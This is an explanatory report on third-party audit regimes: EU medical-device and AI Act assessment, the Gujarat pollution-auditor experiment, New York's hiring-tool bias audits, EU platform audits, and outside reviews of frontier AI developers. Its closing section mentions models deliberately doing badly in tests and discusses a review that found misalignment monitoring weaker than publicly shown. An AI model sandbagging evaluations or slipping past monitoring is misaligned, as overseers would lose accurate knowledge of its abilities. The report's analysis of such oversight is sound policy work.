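On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulations. The proposal would set time limits for certifiers' assessments, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). Casus Consulting's *MDR/IVDR reform proposal COM(2025)1023* (2026) reports that companies could discuss their clinical data with a certifier before applying, and that the smallest firms would pay half the normal fee and other small firms three-quarters. A separate draft regulation covers certifiers' quotations and cost transparency, according to Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*.

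Early conversations should help because so many files arrive incomplete. The other measures add less capacity than they seem to. A time limit doesn't add assessors, so a certifier that is already short of staff has to work faster, check less or take fewer clients. A compulsory discount makes small firms, which already struggle to find a certifier, less profitable to serve.

The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members, including TÜV Rheinland, sell those checks and so have a financial interest in keeping them. Parliament and the member states still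 have to agree on a final text.

### Medical AI under two laws

Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients usually falls into class IIa or higher, so the device rules require a certifier to assess it. If the software uses AI, that requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act, and the same certifier has to assess it against both laws. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the device laws, unlike those for the other products covered here, set out their own assessment procedures instead of using the common modules.

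For the app that looks for signs of a stroke, the device rules require the certifier to check whether clinical evidence shows that the app detects strokes and whether the manufacturer has controlled the risks. The AI Act also requires it to check whether the scans used for training represent the patients who will use the app, and whether a doctor can realistically notice and overrule a mistake. These questions overlap, which is a good reason to have one certifier answer them all. But that certifier needs people who understand both stroke medicine and machine learning, and it will compete for them with hospitals and AI companies.

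The AI duties for devices also start at a bad time, in August 2028, between the two deadlines for replacing old device certificates. Certifiers could be learning to assess AI just as the last of the postponed work is due.

Software also changes more often than implants. Changes to existing certificates already make up about 30% of all device applications. If the maker of the stroke app replaced its model every four months, as the hiring company does, it would do so at least three times during a typical first certification. Assessing a change is usually quicker than assessing a new product, and if the provider has described its changes in advance, the certifier can approve the plan instead of every update. But the certifier must still judge whether the plan is safe, which is probably harder than judging one finished version.

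The Commission wanted to avoid much of this double assessment. Under its December 2025 proposal, according to the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer have applied directly to medical devices. The Commission would only have had to take them into account when writing detailed device rules. In their May 2026 deal on the AI Act, Parliament and the member states rejected that idea and kept devices fully within the Act. The argument continues, since TÜV-Verband's December warning also concerned exemptions from the AI Act in the device reform.

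An exemption would save scarce assessors' time, and the stroke app would still have to pass the clinical checks. But the app might no longer get a specific check of its training data, and average accuracy in a clinical study can hide poor results for a group that the study barely included. If certifiers can't assess everything, it would make more sense to keep that check for software that diagnoses strokes and relax it for software that schedules scans than to drop it for both.

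## Gujarat, India: an experiment on who pays the auditor

PIP chose and paid the certifier that missed its industrial silicone, but nobody has shown that the money made the certifier lenient. To test whether payment affects what auditors report, researchers would have to change who picks and pays the auditor at some companies, leave the others alone, and measure for themselves what the auditors were supposed to measure. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this with factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they found that ordinary auditors routinely passed factories that broke the law, and that changing the auditors' incentives stopped most of this false reporting.

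### How the ordinary audits worked

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court created India's first system of third-party environmental audits, to make up for failing official inspections. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and to the state's environmental regulator.

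Gujarat's audit rules looked strict. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and a factory that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

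But the factory chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, then roughly $480, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices some auditors can't have taken all the samples. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Factory owners then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator ignored the results, but they lost. In 2009 the regulator looked for researchers to help reform the system, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

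### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 in the ordinary system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
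- Staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors beforehand. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants across both groups.

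### Readings just below the limit

The clearest results are for particles in boiler smoke, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the limit. The colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered in a narrow band just under the limit:

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
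|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

The auditors were evidently making numbers up, because the colleges did not find the same cluster. They would have found it if the clustering had an innocent cause, such as factories spending only enough on filters to finish just under the limit, or a regulator friendly to industry setting the limit where most factories already were. An invented number just below the limit keeps the client out of trouble, needs no laboratory and looks less suspicious than a spotless result. Some very clean factories seem to have received such numbers too, which made them look dirtier than they were.

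Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. Ordinary auditors correctly reported only about a third of the readings that were over the limit, while auditors under the new rules correctly reported more than four-fifths. These shares are approximate because errors in the two directions partly cancel out. The gap is close to the one in the invented example, where the bad auditor caught 20% of missing precautions and the competent one caught 80%.

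The auditors did not need to become more skilled to improve this much. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones. Gujarat's auditors were certified and had the right degrees, but they still filed false reports when the client chose and paid them. This matters for AI, where people usually describe the problem as a shortage of expertise.

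### What happened to the pollution

Plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants, and using it lets the researchers average different pollutants. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

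Pollution could fall without more plants complying because the worst plants were so far over the limit. For plants whose waste water got no further treatment, the limit on biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, was 30 milligrams per litre. The colleges' readings at these plants averaged 191, so a plant at that level could make a large cut and still break the law.

The dirtiest plants were also the most likely to face serious penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant up to 1.5 times over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely. An honest audit of a hiring tool would probably achieve much less if the authority that received it never acted.

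The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system, and limiting their influence shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues thought these plants' readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations. They also estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but called these numbers far from definitive.

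In both groups, roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules didn't change that. Some claimed the audit requirement did not apply to them, and the dirtiest plants may have been especially likely not to file. A software provider that wrongly classifies its own product as not high-risk would avoid an audit in much the same way.

### Which part made the difference

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, because the sample was too small to test them separately. Two comparisons give hints about individual changes, but neither was randomised, so something else could explain the results. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the accuracy bonuses began. In the ordinary system, firms that had recently had a measurement repeated became more accurate.

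The parts also seem to depend on each other. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts clients, even when someone repeats a few of the readings. A law that copies only one part may therefore not produce the same result as all four together.

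Gujarat kept most of the package. In 2015 its regulator issued guidelines that require auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the auditors' work must be double-checked, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that auditors receive a predetermined fee.

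India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 copy less of the experiment's design. They assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing companies with which they have financial or family links, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest created by how auditors are paid, and leave fees to guidelines that may come later.

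The experiment differed most from a permanent policy in how the auditors were paid. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment didn't show how factories would react to a compulsory levy. It also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges that repeated the measurements might have started colluding with the auditors.

### More inspections instead

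The same team also tested whether the regulator could improve compliance by sending its own inspectors more often, instead of fixing the audits. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues blamed poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, they estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

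It makes sense to choose auditors at random, but choosing which firms to inspect at random is wasteful if the regulator already knows roughly where violations are likely. Gujarat's regulator had dealt with many of its plants before. An authority that starts supervising hiring software in December 2027 will know far less, and may need some random inspections to learn where violations are likely.

### What other audit markets show

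Research elsewhere points the same way, which suggests that Gujarat's result is not peculiar to the state. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews this research for lessons about AI. Car owners who can choose their own emissions tester tend to pick a lenient one, and testing stations that fail cars lose customers. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

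Changing auditors regularly could address that last problem, but the evidence for rotation is mixed. An auditor who stays longer understands the client better, and Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for more than a year where the client is complicated. A large AI developer is surely complicated enough, since an outsider could need months to learn how it decides to release a model. A fixed term of several years that neither side can extend might be a reasonable compromise.

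Reputation can also keep auditors honest without these reforms, particularly when a few large firms have valuable names to protect. Duflo and colleagues acknowledged this, but noted that reputation hadn't kept reporting reliable in concentrated American markets that lacked oversight. Credit ratings are the usual example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, about three agencies dominated the business, and banks paid them for top ratings on securities that later collapsed.

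### Measuring an AI system twice

Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because both teams could sample the same outlet with the same equipment, and the law set the permitted level. Some checks of AI would suit this method even better. A factory's emissions can change between measurements, but a second auditor can run the same applications through the same version of the hiring tool. Anyone with access to the test data can also count how many applicants were over 55.

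It is much harder to measure whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The answer depends on the tester's skill, and a model may deliberately do badly in a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, notes that such audits have no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree, and a bonus for matching the second auditor's result would encourage both to run the most predictable tests.

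One way around this is to check the auditor's method instead of the answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors document their work well enough for someone else to repeat it, and favours writing down the questions and success criteria in advance. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying certified evaluators for following an approved plan and justifying any changes to it. That should catch auditors who skip the tests, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat, but not those who faithfully carry out a weak plan, unless whoever approves the plan notices the weakness.

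### Which AI proposals borrow from Gujarat

Some American states have passed independence rules for AI auditors, and several proposals would go further and take the choice of auditor away from the company. Raji and colleagues cited the Gujarat experiment when they recommended that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor's fee. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to new models to auditors the developer did not select.

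*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) says that public appointment of auditors would probably reduce conflicts of interest, but that the extra bureaucracy could cause delays and limit the supply of audits. Private auditors might also get less access than officials would.

Kalkar and colleagues have the most detailed plan. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and an independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick its own. A protected reserve would pay for repeating evaluations. A separate oversight body would review a random sample of the evaluators' work, plus the most consequential cases and those that drew credible complaints.

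Under the plan, the administrator would choose among qualified evaluators by rotation or competitive bids, rather than by lottery as in Gujarat. This makes sense because an expert on cyberattacks may know nothing about classroom software, whereas Gujarat could draw from dozens of firms that all did the same measurements. But choosing by judgement gives companies somebody to lobby, so the administrator's independence matters more.

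*Frontier AI Auditing* cites the experiment as one of the few pieces of evidence on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but does not yet recommend a specific one. For its higher levels of assurance, though, it would require someone other than the audited company to pay. In January it also called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. In November, Kalkar and colleagues reported that frontier developers still chose and paid for their own evaluations, and that the fund administrator they had in mind did not yet exist.

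## Two audit duties in force: New York hiring tools and large EU platforms

Two laws already require companies to have outsiders audit their algorithms every year. New York City's law covers automated hiring tools, and the European Union's covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Under both, the company picks and pays its auditor, as factories did in Gujarat's ordinary system. But the results have been very different, largely because New York City officials don't know which employers need an audit, while the European Commission has a list of the platforms that do.

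### How New York's bias audit works

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the software. The penalty for breaking the law is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day.

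The law puts these duties on the employer, whereas the AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider. Each hospital that uses the hiring tool would therefore need an audit, although only the software company has the code and training data, which employers and their auditors usually can't see.

The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool puts through to the next stage. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio. Suppose a tool screens 1,800 applicants for a hospital:

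| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 180 | 22.5% | 0.75 |

Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves a closer look. The ratio for women here is below that threshold, and the tool would have needed to select 12 more women to reach it. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

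Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 complies if it publishes the number, although it may be breaking other anti-discrimination laws.

The audit covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability, so the tool that ranks older nurses too low could get excellent results every year. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks good candidates. Software that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1 for every large group.

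An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a handful of people can distort a ratio. If 30 of the 1,800 applicants were Native American and the tool rejected all of them, the published summary might give no ratio for them. *Null Compliance* found that a fifth of the ratios in the reports it reviewed were missing for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

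Employers may also pool their data with others that use the same tool, so software that disadvantages women at one hospital can look fair when the data comes from 40 hospitals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules largely leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How many employers published an audit

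In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers for the paper *Null Compliance*, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. The researchers verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice. Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both.

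Some of the 95% of employers may have complied with the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A hospital that gives the tool's score half the weight in its decision needs an audit, but one that gives the score 40% and an interview 40% doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants can't check.

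The researchers called this situation "null compliance". If nobody can find an employer's audit, the employer may have broken the law, the law may not apply, or the audit may be on a page that is hard to find. The researchers wrote to the employers to ask, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

Some employers seem to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

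An employer can have a good financial reason to keep quiet. Suppose it has paid for an audit and learned that its tool's ratio for women is 0.7. If publishing the number raises the chance of losing a $5m discrimination case by ten percentage points, publication costs it $500,000 on average. A year of the maximum fine, at one violation a day, comes to $547,500. The employer therefore saves money by hiding the audit unless it thinks the city is at least 91% likely to catch it and impose the maximum. (The law doesn't say whether to count violations per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, so the fine could be higher.)

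Barring published audits from being used in court would remove this incentive, but it would also deprive applicants of evidence. A minimum ratio might work better, because employers would have to fix a tool that falls below it instead of only reporting the result.

Later searches found more audits, but still few. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

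### What the city found, and what the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in the first two years it relied mainly on complaints. Few people complained, probably in part because this kind of harm is hard for applicants to notice.

Filing a complaint was also difficult. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, had staff call the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

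The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consultancy that offers such audits. The department had not used its written procedure for these reviews or the help available from the city's technology office.

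All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so they were probably more cooperative than most. The department's review couldn't have caught an employer that used a tool and published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and consult the technology office. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Relying on complaints saves money, but this law gives applicants very few grounds for complaint. The department also declined to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found.

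### More staff in 2026, but no wave of imitators

The department now has more capacity to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that the department has a new research and analytics division. Sam Levine, who became commissioner after the Comptroller's audit, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn he set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

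His early priorities include algorithmic decisions, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protection. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as quiet but warned employers that it could tighten quickly. More staff will help most if they look for employers that use a hiring tool but have not published an audit.

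Other American legislators have copied the notices more readily than the audits. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 draws on New York's but requires employers only to tell people about the software. If somebody sues for discrimination, a court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias. This gives employers a reason to test even though no rule requires it, but applicants may never see the results. Illinois also chose to require notices, and it banned AI that has a discriminatory effect. In June 2026 it postponed the detailed rules.

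### How the EU audits large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services deal with illegal content, advertising and risks to their users. Its strictest duties apply to services that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. Article 37 requires each of these services to pay for an independent audit every year (Google, 2025). The audit covers duties ranging from handling complaints to labelling advertisements.

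A DSA auditor can see much more than a New York one. The platform has to give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, and answer the auditor's questions. The independence rules are also more detailed. The auditor may not sell the platform related services for a year before or after the audit, charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

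The Commission's rules for DSA audits require reasonable assurance, the higher of two levels that accountants distinguish. The auditor has to gather enough evidence to say that the company complied, so that a wrong conclusion is unlikely but still possible. For limited assurance, the auditor does fewer checks and reports only that it noticed nothing wrong.

For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes. The platform then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. It must publish that report within three months of receiving the audit.

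To check whether a platform tells people what it decided about the illegal posts they reported, an auditor can examine the company's internal controls, such as its procedure for sending those messages, or take a sample of reports and see whether the messages went out. TÜV Rheinland checked only internal controls at PIP. Most DSA auditors combined the two methods. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), no platform's controls for the systems that recommend posts and videos were good enough for the auditor to rely on them alone.

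### Two rounds of results

The first reports came out in late 2024 and the second round a year later. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's four largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. These figures come from KPMG, which audits platforms itself, and from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
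| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

So most platforms failed overall while meeting most of their duties. Auditors paid by the platforms still reported that the platforms had broken the law, which ordinary auditors in Gujarat seldom did. Many of the failures, such as a late message or a missing figure, were easy to establish, which probably helped.

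Negative conclusions became less common for some duties between the rounds. For recommendation systems, their share fell from 13–25%, depending on the duty, to zero, and for manipulative design it fell from about 26% to 5%. Platforms may have fixed what their auditors criticised.

Other results got worse. The share of platforms that failed to notify people properly about decisions on reported content rose from 15% to 43%. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any platform in 2025. The second round included four platforms that the first did not, so the averages cover different groups of platforms.

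The conclusions also depend on how each auditor reads the law. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms that influencers use. Every auditor found that the platform met its duty to let users declare paid promotion, but the auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with different degrees of care.

### Where the auditors held back

The DSA's most ambitious duties are to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights, public debate and public health. These duties have no settled benchmarks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 of the first audit reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether the platform had documented its assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure.

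A large EU platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when an assessment is needed. They didn't say whether any feature already launched should have had one, which would have required deciding what "critical" means. The platforms therefore largely set the standard for their own audits, much as a provider under the AI Act decides whether its system is accurate enough.

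The auditors gave no opinion on some duties. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised its members to withhold judgement in many cases where the Commission was already investigating the same duty. In the first round, auditors withheld judgement on systemic risks for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They said this was because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them.

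The risk of missing evidence that somebody else holds is a weak reason to say nothing, because every auditor faces it. It would be better for auditors to report what they saw and state its limits. As it is, the public gets the least information about the platforms the Commission suspects most. In 2025 the auditors again issued no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, didn't follow the industry's advice. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI still concluded that the company had failed to assess and reduce systemic risks properly. It found, for example, that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system affected those risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but couldn't produce it.

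X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, arguing that the Commission might reach a different view. It then hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO withheld judgement on the duties under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it. But X was one of only two platforms out of 19 that changed auditor after the first round, and the only one of the 19 with negative conclusions on systemic risks. Even if X had other reasons for the change, the next auditor will notice that FTI was replaced after reaching negative conclusions.

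### What the Commission did

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120m for breaching transparency duties, including by keeping an archive of advertisements that lacked essential data. This was its first fine under the DSA. The Commission based the decision on its own investigation, which began almost a year before the first audit reports came out. The systemic risk case, where FTI had been most critical, was still open at the time.

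By January 2026, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information under the DSA, which led to 15 investigations. Those investigations resulted in the X fine and in binding promises from two other platforms. TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos, and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people using sensitive personal data.

The audits may have helped the Commission choose what to ask about, but its published decisions don't show how much. Some evidence also suggests that the annual reports and audits have not changed how platforms treat the larger risks. Liberties, a campaign group, compared the platforms' first and second risk reports and found no meaningful change in how they described and dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

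### Why the results differed

| | New York's Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the audit | Bias by race and sex in hiring software | Most of a platform's duties under the DSA |
| Who decides whether a company is covered | The employer | The Commission, which publishes a list |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The employer | The platform |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's own website | The report, minus confidential parts, which the Commission also receives in full |
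| Enforcement | A city department, mainly after complaints | The Commission, on its own initiative |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The public list probably makes the most difference. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 platforms required to publish an audit report had done so, and anyone could see that Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not. In New York, nobody knows how many employers are required to have an audit, so an employer that publishes nothing doesn't stand out. The Commission also had a much easier job, since it supervises a few dozen giant companies with large legal departments, while the city deals with thousands of employers.

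Hiring software under the AI Act will fall between the two. Providers will decide for themselves whether their software is high-risk, as New York's employers do, but inspectors will at least have a register of the products whose providers claimed an exemption. New York could similarly require employers to register every screening tool, including those they think the law doesn't cover. *Null Compliance* suggests going further and extending the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives its output.

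Neither law gives auditors much independence from their clients. A New York employer can keep an unfavorable audit off its website, with little risk so far. A large EU platform must publish its audit report, but it can hire a different auditor the following year. The EU rule is the better safeguard, because FTI's findings on X remain public even though X has replaced the firm.

### The case for imperfect audits

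Defenders of these laws can reply that both created public records and a market for audits. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations only because 32 companies had posted audits. Without Article 37, nobody outside X would have known that it couldn't produce its data risk assessment. Auditors have also had to develop methods for questions that few had tried to answer, which should make the next audits cheaper and better.

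The duty to measure may also change what companies do, even if the published reports are of little use to the public. *Null Compliance* criticizes Local Law 144 but suggests that its most likely benefit is making employers examine their tools. One employer told its researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. If others did the same, biased software now affects fewer applicants there, though the recruiters who replaced it may be biased too.

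These are good reasons to improve the laws instead of repealing them. But if New York's employers learn that a weak audit is as safe as a thorough one, they will buy the cheaper one, and careful auditors will struggle to compete.

Hardly anyone inspected employers in New York, where few published audits and some hid the ones they had. The Commission supervises platforms in the EU, and nearly all of them published a detailed report. Many also corrected at least some of the faults it identified. Nobody has yet measured whether either law reduced discrimination or harm to users. Duflo and colleagues could answer the equivalent question in Gujarat because they measured the pollution themselves. Researchers could similarly compare what platform users see before and after an audit. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request the platforms' internal data for such studies.

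## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

The largest online platforms in the EU must give an auditor access to their premises and data every year. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have so far mostly decided what private reviewers may examine. Some evaluators get access to a model for a few weeks, and a handful now work in a developer's office. The conclusions they can support depend on what the company shows them.

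### What each kind of access can show

At the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could use only what any customer could, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The proposal describes several deeper kinds of access, which answer different questions:

| What the outsider gets | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an ordinary user can get harmful results from it | Unreleased models and the company's own practices |
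| Direct access to the model, with safety filters switched off | How well the model does dangerous tasks if the filters fail | Abilities that a more skilled tester would have found |
| Internal documents, such as risk assessments and incident reports | Whether the company's reasoning holds up, and whether it followed its own policies on paper | Whether the documents match what people did |
| Interviews with staff | How people really decide to release a model, and whether anyone objected | What staff don't know or won't say |
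| Training data, logs and the model's internal workings | Whether the company trained something it didn't disclose, and whether a model scores below its real ability | Falsified records |

In June 2026, access to Claude Mythos 5 was not enough for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to determine the limits of the model's abilities. Before Anthropic released the model, METR ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that setting an upper limit on its abilities would require more hard tasks. A little extra information from Anthropic supported METR's view that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress.

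Documents and interviews can reveal things that no test of the product would. The FAA would not have learned from flying a 737 MAX that Boeing's own assessors had questioned MCAS. An outsider who read the assessors' messages and talked to them might have found out in an afternoon.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security content, notes that Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report.

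To support this rating, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm if a model did misbehave.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from the company and says none altered a conclusion.

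The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

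The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

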